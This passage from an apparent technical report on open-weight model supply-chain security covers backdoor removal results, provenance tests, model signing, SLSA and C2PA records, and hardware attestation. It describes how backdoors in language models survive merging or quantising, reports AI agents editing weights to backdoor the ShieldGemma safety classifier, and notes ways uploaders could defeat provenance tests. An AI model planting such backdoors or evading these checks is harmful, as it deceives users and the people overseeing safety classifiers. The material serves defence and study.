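| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 29% | 1% | 7% |
| Pruning (removing less important weights) | 82% | 82% | 72% |
| Quantising | 85% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour. Fine-tuning removed most of it, while quantising made almost no difference.

The 29% in the first column is misleading, because the fine-tuned models also answered 28% of harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had nearly eliminated the trigger's effect but had also weakened the models' ordinary safeguards. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to clean it should therefore also retest it without a trigger.

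These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. The two studies used different backdoors and training methods. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were also most persistent in the largest models, whereas the models here had 7 to 13 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning may well remove a simple backdoor, but it is not a reliable way to remove one that an attacker designed to last.

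*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) also found quantising to be an unreliable defence. AI agents inserted backdoors by directly editing the weights of models that handle both images and text. After Claude Opus 5.5 edited ShieldGemma 2, which checks images for unsafe content, the backdoor still worked every time at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and the model otherwise behaved normally. In several other edited models, quantising removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. For example, a version of ShieldGemma edited by Claude Mythos 5.2 labelled every image safe at 4 bits.

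For merges, the best evidence comes from the LoRATK experiments. When Liu and colleagues merged a useful adapter with a backdoored one that changed the same parts of the model, the result depended heavily on the backdoor. A backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests still worked 98% of the time, but one that made it always give the same insulting reply worked less than 1% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the insult backdoor's training examples with more varied insults, which cost less than a dollar, it worked 28% of the time.

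Someone who unknowingly merges in a backdoored adapter may destroy the backdoor by luck, but an attacker who expects people to merge adapters can make the backdoor more likely to survive. These experiments merged adapters, and the outcome could be different for complete models.

### Testing a claim of descent from the outside

The base-model field is only a claim, so researchers have looked for ways to check it against the models themselves. Some tests only require sending prompts and reading the replies.

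Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent. They send both models the same short, random prompts and record the first token of each reply. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would complete them in the same way. The statistic is the agreement rate:

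μ = number of prompts with the same first token ÷ total number of prompts

No fixed value of μ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The test therefore includes control models, which perform similar tasks to the supposed parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. For each control i, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more often than with that control, or μ ≤ μᵢ. The test reports descent only if it rejects this null hypothesis for every control.

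Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts. The suspect model gives the same first token as its supposed parent on 520 of them. It agrees with three controls less often:

| Control model | Agreements | z | p-value | Must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 380 | 6.29 | Under 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| A | 410 | 4.93 | Under 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| C | 450 | 3.13 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |

The z column measures the difference between two agreement rates in units of the variation expected by chance. With p as the average of the two rates and T as the number of prompts, the standard formula is

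z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T)

For control C, the rates are 0.52 and 0.45, so p is 0.485 and z is 0.07 ÷ 0.0224, or about 3.13. If the suspect were no closer to the supposed parent than to C, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 tests.

The last column corrects for chance results, which become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. The Holm-Bonferroni method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 3, the second with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the third with 0.05. All three p-values pass, so the test reports descent.

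Suppose control C had agreed on 490 prompts. Then z would be 1.34 and the p-value 0.09, so the test could not confirm descent. With 3,000 prompts and the same agreement rates, z would rise to 2.32 and the p-value would fall to 0.01, low enough for the test to confirm descent. More prompts help the test detect weaker similarities, but these don't always come from descent. Two unrelated medical models might agree often because they were trained on similar text.

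Nikolić and colleagues saw this trade-off when they tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parent models their method named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child links. With 500 prompts on the more varied of their two collections, 95% of the parents it named were correct, but it found only 56% of the links.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from the varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported parents were correct. A coding model will look related to any other coding model if all the controls are general chatbots.

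None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. An uploader could fine-tune a model heavily or add noise to its answers until it no longer resembles its parent. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that also needs only text replies from the suspect model, assumes that the uploader doesn't know which prompts the tester will use, though they may know how the method works.

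### Comparing the weights

Anyone who can download both models can run a stronger test. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models began training from separate sets of random weights. A fine-tune violates this hypothesis because it started from its parent's weights.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping unit 17 with unit 942, along with their connections, wouldn't change the model's answers. In two separately trained models, unit 17 of one has no particular relation to unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but doesn't normally reorder them, so unit 17 of a fine-tune still resembles unit 17 of its parent.

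For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then calculates the rank correlation between the paired units' positions in the two models. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random and the correlation is close to zero. If one is a fine-tune of the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position and the correlation is close to one. The test converts each layer's result into a p-value and combines the p-values.

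Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, more than a third of the number used for Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

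An uploader can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's answers. The researchers built a second version that doesn't depend on the original order. In many models, each feed-forward part has two sets of weights that share the same units, so anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way. The second version pairs the two models' units separately for each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward parts and retrained that part from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

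| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The suspect is no closer to the supposed parent than to a control | The two models started from separate random weights |
| Statistic | Share of prompts with the same first token | Correlation between the positions of matching units |
| Data needed | Replies to about 3,000 prompts, plus control models | Both sets of weights |
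| False positives | 5% to 10% of reported parents | Set by the user in the first version, only estimated in the second |
| Missed relatives | 10% to 20% | None of 69 pairs |

The weight test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, because two fine-tunes of the same base also share a starting point. It also classifies a model as independent if it started from new random weights and learned by imitating another model's answers. Such a model could copy much of the other's behaviour, including its faults, without having any of its weights.

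### What proof of descent leaves open

Neither test can show that a derivative is safe, because a malicious fine-tune is still derived from its base model. The Qwen3-8B adapter that JFrog's researchers trained to steal secrets would probably pass both tests once merged into the model. So would PoisonGPT, whose makers changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B and left the rest almost untouched. A careful attacker changes as little as possible, so the result resembles the trusted base even more closely.

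A quantised copy is easier to check than a fine-tune because it should contain nothing new. If the uploader used simple rounding and published the settings, someone else can repeat the conversion from the lab's original and compare the weights. Some methods use sample text to decide how to round, so the checker would need the same text. A fine-tune has no reference to compare against, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's, and nobody can tell from the differences alone which are harmful.

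The tests are more useful for exposing false claims. If an uploader describes a model as a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B but its weights show no relation to that model, the uploader is either mistaken or lying. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, a hub could also use the tests to find derivatives whose uploaders left the base-model field blank.

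## What does a signature on a model prove?

A signature can show that the holder of a certain key or account approved an exact set of files. Comparing weights can show that one model descends from another, but not who released a particular set of files. The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the written specification, which followed in June.

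### How OMS signs a model

The software signs a whole folder at once:

1. It computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and any Python code.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, called a Sigstore bundle.

The bundle is usually named model.sig and sits beside the model, whose own files don't change. To verify a download, the software first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2. The signed copy passes, but the check fails with the message "Signature mismatch" after the user deletes config.json.

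OMS requires a model's files to match as a set. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that people could mix signed files from different releases. An attacker could pair a lab's new weights with its old loading script, which might have a known flaw, and each file would still have a valid signature.

The signature covers only that folder, not any code the model fetches from a second repository. A signature also doesn't stop signers from changing their own models. Mir2k, the account that put malicious chat templates into its own models in November 2026, could have signed every version.

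### Ordinary keys and Sigstore

OMS lets signers choose how to prove their identity. One option is an ordinary key pair, with or without a certificate from a company or certificate authority. The signer then has to keep the private key secret for years, perhaps on dedicated hardware, and get the public key to everyone who might want to check a model.

The other option is Sigstore, a free public service that replaces the long-lived key with a login. (Every OMS signature file is called a Sigstore bundle, even if the signer used an ordinary key.) Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the login method as the default and explains how it works. The signer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training system presents its own identity. The signing software creates a temporary pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that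 ties the public key to that identity. The software signs the manifest with the private key, then deletes the key.

The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to *No, not RSA-2048*, a report by the software-security company Chainguard. That is long enough to sign a model, but people may want to check the signature years later. Sigstore therefore records each signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The entry shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired.

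Account owners can also use the log to detect misuse. A lab can search it for signatures in the lab's name that it didn't authorize, which would reveal a thief or a rogue employee. This works only if someone checks the log, and the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it for their own identity.

### Knowing which signer to expect

The signing command works with default settings, but users have to configure the verification command. Sigstore explains that verification has "no sensible defaults" because the software can't determine whose signature the user wants. IBM says, for example, that a user checking one of its Granite models has to enter the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and name the provider that confirmed who controls that address, which is IBM's own login service.

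The user needs to get this information from somewhere other than the model's page, because an impostor's page will list the impostor's address. The lab's own website is a better source, for the same reason that it is the best place to find a link to the lab's account.

Even large companies don't always distribute a model separately from the certificate used to check it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NGC, its model catalogue. An intruder who controlled all of NGC could replace all three, and the check would pass. A user who had saved the original certificate would notice the change.

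### One changed byte

Suppose a lab signs a model and a company downloads a copy from a mirror, a server that hosts copies of other people's files. The company already knows the lab's signing identity. Somebody with access to the mirror has changed one byte of one weight file.

The signature on the manifest is still valid, because the manifest hasn't changed. But the altered file's hash no longer matches the one on the list, so verification fails. The attacker can try to hide the change, or avoid changing anything:

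| What the attacker does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte of a weight file | The file's hash doesn't match the manifest |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | The lab's signature doesn't match the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest | The signer isn't the lab |
| Deletes the signature | There is nothing to check |
| Offers an old release with its original signature | Everything matches |

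The software catches the first three. But when the signature is missing, the company is safe only if it knows that the lab signs all its releases and it refuses any unsigned copy.

The old release passes because the lab signed it. The lab may have withdrawn it since, perhaps because of a dangerous flaw, but an OMS signature on its own doesn't show whether a release is current. The Update Framework (TUF), a signing system for software repositories, addresses this. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that TUF's signed list of files has a version number that can only go up, so a client that has seen version 12 will reject version 11. A second signed statement, which soon expires, confirms that the list is current. This stops an attacker from showing a user the same old list forever.

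### A malicious model with a valid signature

Suppose an impersonator copies a lab's model page, uploads a malicious model and signs it with a new Gmail account whose address contains the lab's name. The page includes a verification command with that address filled in. A user pastes the command into a terminal and sees "Verification succeeded".

The message is correct, because the holder of the account approved these files and nobody has altered them since. The user wrongly assumes that the account belongs to the lab. If they had entered the lab's real signing identity, the check would have failed.

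In 2023 Google wrote that "Model signatures make attacks similar to PoisonGPT detectable". PoisonGPT was an altered EleutherAI model published under the misspelled name EleuterAI. Google reasoned that a tampered model would either fail verification or lead investigators back to the attacker.

The first half is right if EleutherAI has signed the original and the user knows its signing identity and checks the download against it. Someone who misreads "EleuterAI" on a web page could just as easily misread it in an email address.

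The second half is weaker, because the signature leads to an account, not a person. Anyone can open a free account under a false name. The log entry would still help investigators, since the attacker can't delete it and it would link everything else the same account had signed.

Google's two outcomes also leave out an attacker's easiest option, which is to leave the model unsigned. Hardly anyone signed models in 2023, so a missing signature would not have looked strange. Signatures expose an attack like PoisonGPT only to people who already know that the real lab signs its models.

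Google also proposed that hubs put a badge on all signed models to steer users towards them. The impersonator's model would get that badge too, so the badge would help only if it showed who signed the model and users read it. Google (2025) later made the stronger claim that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. But an attacker could meet that condition by training a malicious model on their own secure infrastructure.

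HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, is more careful and says that a signed model still needs scanning. It gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates contained a backdoor that went unnoticed for months, partly because the updates had a valid digital signature. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, so it benefits from this advice, but the SolarWinds example supports it.

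### If the hub itself is breached

A hub displays a hash beside each large file and warns users about files its scanners have flagged. The hashes and warnings help as long as the hub is working properly, but an intruder who controls the hub's servers could replace a model, update the displayed hash and remove the warning.

Users who saved an earlier revision's hash are protected, but a new user has no hash to compare against. Nesbitt makes this point about the hashes that programmers save for software packages. A saved hash shows that a file's bytes haven't changed since the programmer saved the hash, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes".

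A signature from the lab solves this problem if the lab keeps its key or signing account away from the hub. The intruder can replace every file on the hub but can't produce the lab's signature on the new ones. Even someone downloading the model for the first time would detect the replacement if they know which signer to expect.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the labs had signed their models independently, anyone could have checked a particular model instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

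A hub can make signing much easier by doing it for its uploaders, but that gives up some of this protection. In a prototype on Kaggle, which Google owns, the hub signed each model during the upload, so uploaders didn't have to do anything new. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the hub confirmed the uploader's identity to Sigstore, obtained a short-lived certificate and stored the signature with the model.

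The signature names the hub account that uploaded the model, which the model's page already displays. An impostor can therefore get a valid signature under their own account name, so OpenSSF seems optimistic in saying that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. Most of the protection against impostors would come from the prototype's restriction on who can sign on behalf of an organisation.

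If an intruder took over a hub of this kind, they might be able to sign malicious models as any uploader. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off for software packages. When the registry signs, authors have less work, but users can't detect changes made while the registry held the package. The prototype has one advantage over an ordinary registry signature, because Sigstore's public log would record the intruder's signatures. A lab that watched the log could warn users, though perhaps only after people had downloaded the model.

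TUF limits the damage differently, by dividing powers among several keys. The key that approves files can stay offline, while the one that has to stay online can only confirm that the list of approved files is current. An intruder who steals the online key therefore can't add or change a file.

### Signatures and quantised copies

A lab's signature no longer verifies a model once someone converts it. Quantising changes every weight file, so none of the new hashes match the lab's manifest. Many people who run models at home use only quantised copies, and Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that these users can't use a signature on the original to decide which copy to accept.

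The person who converts a model can sign the converted copy. The signature proves who made the copy, but a dishonest converter can also put a valid signature on a doctored one. Showing that a copy is faithful to the original still requires repeating the conversion and comparing the results.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to reproduce its files exactly. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but no repository fully recorded how its maker had built the conversion software. This matters because different processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, which changes the finished file.

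The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The model cards gave enough information to reproduce only one. After the researchers supplied two missing details, the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight matched exactly. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the right settings.

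So converters could let anyone check their work, at least for recent releases, by publishing a few more settings and the calibration data they used to decide which weights matter most. When the researchers recalculated this data from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished model. Even an exact match doesn't rule out that the original model's maker designed it to turn harmful when quantised.

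### How many models have signatures?

NVIDIA has gone furthest in adopting model signing. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signed models. The models' pages have a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's example is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature proves that NVIDIA published this copy, but proving that Meta approved it would require a signature from Meta.

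IBM's signatures for its Granite models are still experimental, and IBM warns that changes to the feature could break existing uses. Nobody seems to have counted the models with an OMS signature across all hubs. A search of Sigstore's log would give only a partial count, because the log leaves out models signed with ordinary keys.

Hugging Face supports a different kind of signature, on changes to a repository. Its storage system, Git, controls who may upload a change but doesn't check the author's name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns that anyone can label a change as the work of Elon Musk. To prove authorship, an uploader can sign the change with GPG, an older signing tool, and add their public key to their Hugging Face account. The hub then marks the change "Verified", which shows only that the signature matches a key on the uploader's account. This label is easy to confuse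 with the Verified badge on an organisation's page.

A signature is also hard for outsiders to check. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's public keys, and the reply was that Hugging Face didn't offer this. Without the keys, users have to trust the hub's label, which they can't rely on if someone breaches the hub. An attacker who took over an account could probably also add their own key and get the same label.

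Schorlemmer and colleagues measured how often people used these signatures in 2023, along with signatures in three software registries, including Maven Central (Java packages) and Docker Hub (container images). They counted only projects with at least five versions.

| Registry | What people sign | Signed in 2023 | Valid share of signatures | Validly signed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | About 71% |
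| Docker Hub | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | About 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Changes to a model | 0.1% | 23.9% | About 0.015% |

On Hugging Face, people signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and the hub could verify 296 of those signatures, or about one for every 6,800 changes. The hub marks a signed change "Unverified" even if the uploader just never added the matching key, so the other signatures weren't necessarily forged. Researchers asked Hugging Face for access to the keys to find out more, but it declined.

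These figures are almost three years old and predate OMS. They also measure something narrower than whether a model is signed. An unsigned change can follow a signed one, so a repository with some verified changes may still contain files that no signature covers.

### What made people sign their packages

The registry's own rules had the clearest influence on signing rates. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and nearly all its packages have one. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate then fell. Docker Hub's rate rose after a September 2019 update made information about an image's origin easier to see.

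Schorlemmer and colleagues found no measurable rise in signing after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, or even on Docker Hub after Docker Hub itself was breached. They also found that authors who had signed a package once usually kept signing it, so getting started seems to be the main obstacle. The study compares registries that differ in many ways, so it can't prove that the rules caused the differences in signing, but the gap between 97% and 1% would be hard to explain without the rules.

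Requiring signatures doesn't ensure that people sign correctly, though. More than a quarter of Maven Central's signatures in 2023 failed verification, mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys. Docker Hub had no failures because its built-in tool won't upload a bad signature.

The newer systems on PyPI and npm use Sigstore to try to avoid problems with keys. PyPI stopped accepting the old kind of signature in May 2023. In November 2024 it introduced attestations, which Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes as an improvement partly because their keys are easier to use. Developers who already publish packages through an automated system that PyPI trusts usually get attestations without changing anything. At the launch, Sigstore reported that just over 5% of the 360 most downloaded projects (about 19) already had them. That can't be compared directly with the 0.2% of files in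 2023, because large projects are more likely to automate publishing.

npm made the change more slowly. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that npm introduced signed build records in April 2023, but developers had to ask for them. Since July 2025 developers who use its trusted publishing system get them by default.

This history suggests that model hubs won't get many signatures by recommending them. A hub would probably have to require signatures or create them during upload, as in the Kaggle prototype.

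### Stolen signing identities

A thief with a lab's private key can sign anything as the lab. The lab can revoke the key by announcing that nobody should trust it any more, but every user has to hear the announcement. Revocation also casts doubt on the lab's older, genuine signatures. In the 2023 figures for PyPI, 18.5% of all signatures failed because the key's owner had revoked it.

Sigstore reduces the risk because there is no long-lived key to steal. An attacker who gets into the signing account can still sign models until the owner regains control. Those signatures stay valid after their certificates expire, because the log shows they were made before the certificates expired. Users can't tell them from the lab's own signatures by checking the signature alone, so the lab has to tell users which releases to reject, for example by publishing their hashes.

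The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, shows both the limits and the value of signed records. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious versions had valid attestations because they came out of the project's own release system. The attackers published a later batch with a stolen access token, and those versions had no attestations. Checking for an attestation would have stopped only the later batch, but the difference helped investigators work out how the attackers had published each batch.

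An identity can also pass to a new owner without theft. Sigstore identifies an automated system on GitHub partly by its repository's name, and a name can become available again, as abandoned account names did on Hugging Face. npm had a related problem because its trusted publishing settings referred to a repository by name rather than permanent ID. After researchers reported this, npm began cancelling settings that nobody validated within 48 hours.

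On 3 December 2026 Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore's software that let anyone with a single stolen login token keep signing new files indefinitely, although the certificate should have expired after ten minutes. Chainguard had reported it on 22 November, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day. People who verify signatures need the update, because older versions may still accept a forged one.

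### Signatures that nobody checks

A signature protects only the people who verify it, and verification is often too much work. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, checks file hashes automatically, but users have to check the signature by hand. They have to find the right model version in NIM, download the model, signature and certificate, and then run the verification command. Few people will do this for every model. Nguyen and colleagues found no pattern of checking even file hashes in the projects they studied.

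The oldest signing system on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, has the same weakness. According to Nesbitt, authors rarely use it, and the installer checks a signature only if the user asks it to. Linux distributions avoid the problem because their installers check packages against the distribution's own key, which users don't have to know exists. This is possible because one organisation builds all the packages from source code that a vetted group has uploaded. A model hub has a huge number of unrelated uploaders, so a single key would not work.

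Sigstore's developers suggest that hubs could verify signatures and display the results, and that users could either rely on those results or verify the signatures themselves. Relying on the hub is much better than no check, and would catch files that changed on the way to the hub. But it fails if the hub is breached, which is when users most need an independent check.

Google's 2023 plan included building signature verification into the functions that programs use to load models, so that users wouldn't need a separate command. The loading library would still need a record of which signer to expect. It could save the signer's identity the first time a user loads a model, and stop if a later version has a different signer or none. That would protect existing users if a thief took over the lab's hub account but not its signing identity. It wouldn't help someone whose first download came from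 an impostor, because the library would save the impostor as the expected signer.

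## What can a provenance record show about how a model was made?

A provenance record describes the data, code and base model that went into a model. A signature doesn't show this history, but it does show that the model's files haven't changed.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds:

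- **Integrity:** the model has this hash.
- **Provenance:** the model came out of this process, with these inputs.
- **Property:** the model has some other feature, such as a certain score on a benchmark.

All three depend on who makes the claim. CoSAI recommends that users first decide which signers they trust, then check the signature, then believe the claim. If a claim turns out to be false, they should trust that signer less.

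### The parts of an attestation

The usual format for such claims is in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about steps in making software. An in-toto attestation has three parts:

- **Subject:** the names and hashes of the files that the statement is about.
- **Predicate:** the claim itself, with a label for the type of claim so that software can read it.
- **Signer:** the key or identity behind the signature, which covers both of the other parts.

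OMS already uses this format. Its list of file hashes is an in-toto statement with an integrity claim, and the format can also hold other claims. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among the details they hope to add.

CoSAI points out that a claim signed at the end of training is stronger than the same claim signed at publication, because an insider could have changed the model in between. It recommends signing at both points.

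### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a build system turned source code into a finished program. In 2023 Google proposed using it for models, with training as the "build" and the dataset as one of its dependencies. SLSA grades the build process by how hard its record is to forge:

| Build level | What SLSA requires | What that means for training |
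|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No record |
| 1 | A record of the build, which may be unsigned | The developer's software lists the data, code and settings |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | A training service signs for what it ran |
| 3 | The service also isolates each run and keeps the signing key out of its reach | The developer's own training code can't forge the record |

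A level 1 record may be backed only by the developer's word, while a level 2 record is backed by a service that monitored the build. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype from Ghent University, applies this idea to models. Its training platform, rather than the developer, hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record, so the developer can't alter the files later without detection.

A high level doesn't mean the inputs were safe. The ChainDrop worm's malicious npm packages had valid build records because the attackers had changed the source code before the build began. A level also covers only one step, so a quantised copy could have a level 3 record even though nobody recorded anything about the fine-tune it came from.

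### From dataset to quantised copy

Suppose a lab trains a base model, a software company fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, and a hobbyist converts the result into a 4-bit GGUF file. A full history needs four records:

| Link | What its record should contain | What is unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Hashes of the files, their sources and any filtering | Where the text came from, and whether anyone changed it before training |
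| Base model | Hashes of the weights, dataset, training code and settings | What the lab trained the model on |
| Fine-tune | Hashes of the new weights, the base model and the extra data, plus the code and settings | Whether the company started from the lab's files or an altered copy |
| Quantised copy | Hashes of the GGUF file and the fine-tune, plus the converter's version, settings and any calibration data | Whether the hobbyist added anything |

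The hash of the base model's weights links the lab's record to the company's, so it must appear as the subject of the first and as an input in the second. The model's name isn't enough, since a stranger can register an abandoned name. In *Atlas*, a prototype from Intel (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), each record also contains the hash of the record for every input, so nobody can later attach a different history to the same file.

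If the company publishes no record, nothing connects the hobbyist's record to the lab's. The hobbyist can still prove which fine-tune the GGUF file came from, and the lab can still prove how it trained the base model. A user would know that the conversion was faithful, but not how the fine-tune was made. CoSAI expects such gaps to be common because developers will adopt these records at different speeds.

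### Inventories, manifests and stages of maturity

Several other formats overlap with in-toto and SLSA. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, licences and software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first designed for ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

C2PA is a standard best known for labelling photographs and AI-generated images with their origin. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to models. The record for a fine-tune or an adapter lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with a hash. The guidance also suggests a record for each training checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), so that users can trace two later releases to the point where they split. The guidance has no section on quantised copies.

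| Format | What it mainly records | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The hash of every file in the model | Anyone with the files who knows which signer to expect |
| SLSA record | The process, its inputs and the system that ran it | Anyone can check the signature, but the process rests on the build service's word |
| SPDX or CycloneDX | The ingredients, licences and software | Anyone can read it, but the signature is optional |
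| C2PA manifest | The files and the ingredients they came from | Anyone can check the signature and the hashes of any ingredients they can download |

The formats can work together. For example, C2PA proposes using its own format to sign SPDX 2.3 files, because they are unsigned and an attacker could edit both the inventory and the hashes in it.

CoSAI describes adoption in three stages. In the first, a developer signs the model as a single object. In the second, signatures link a model to the models and data it depends on. In the third, the records are detailed and structured enough for software to enforce rules, such as a ban on models trained on unapproved datasets. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes enforcing such rules with a gate that would check a model's records and scan its files before letting it into a company's systems.

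### What people publish today

Most models on hubs haven't reached even the first stage, and NVIDIA's signed models have reached only that one. Tan and colleagues say that developers rarely tie their claims about training to the files cryptographically. Spoczynski and colleagues reported in 2025 that some people were beginning to use SLSA for fine-tuning. They had to write their own software to use C2PA with models because the existing tools were so poor. Nobody seems to have counted how many models on Hugging Face have a signed record of their training.

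There are better figures on the raw material for such records. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to build CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The uploaders hadn't published these inventories. The tool assembled them from the models' pages and files, so they show how much a user could find out:

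| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Known technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. That score is inflated, because 20 of the points are for fields the tool fills in by itself, such as the inventory's own serial number. But the tool also probably missed some information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, though many model cards have a section on it.

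Even the 39% figure overstates what is known about training data, because a dataset's name on a model card is only the uploader's claim. The name doesn't show which version of the dataset the uploader used or whether they also used other datasets.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The summary covers details such as the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. It doesn't have to include hashes or a signature, so nobody can use it to connect a particular model file to particular data. Most fine-tunes and quantised copies are outside the rule, because the European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

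### Which claims can an outsider check?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test several of the claims in its record:

| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| These are the files in the record | Hash them |
| The model scored 80% on this benchmark | Run the benchmark |
| The quantised copy came from this fine-tune | Repeat the conversion, if the record is detailed enough |
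| The fine-tune came from this base model | Compare the two models' weights |
| The developer used this dataset | No reliable way |
| The developer used nothing else | No reliable way |

The last two matter most for finding a backdoor. A developer could truthfully list five datasets, leave out a sixth that contained the poisoned examples, and sign the record. The signature would be valid, and every hash in the record would match.

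In theory, an outsider could repeat a small model's training and compare the results. The results rarely match exactly, because small rounding differences build up during training. Repeating a large model's training would also cost as much as the original run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce evidence during the original training run.

### Hardware that vouches for a training run

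Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter through software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the loaded software when the program starts, then signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote user can then check what is running before trusting its results.

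*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware attestation to produce records of training, fine-tuning and quantising. It runs on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor for AI. It hashes the inputs as they enter the protected area, runs the task, hashes the output and puts all the hashes into a report that the hardware signs. The H100 supplies a separate attestation of its own state.

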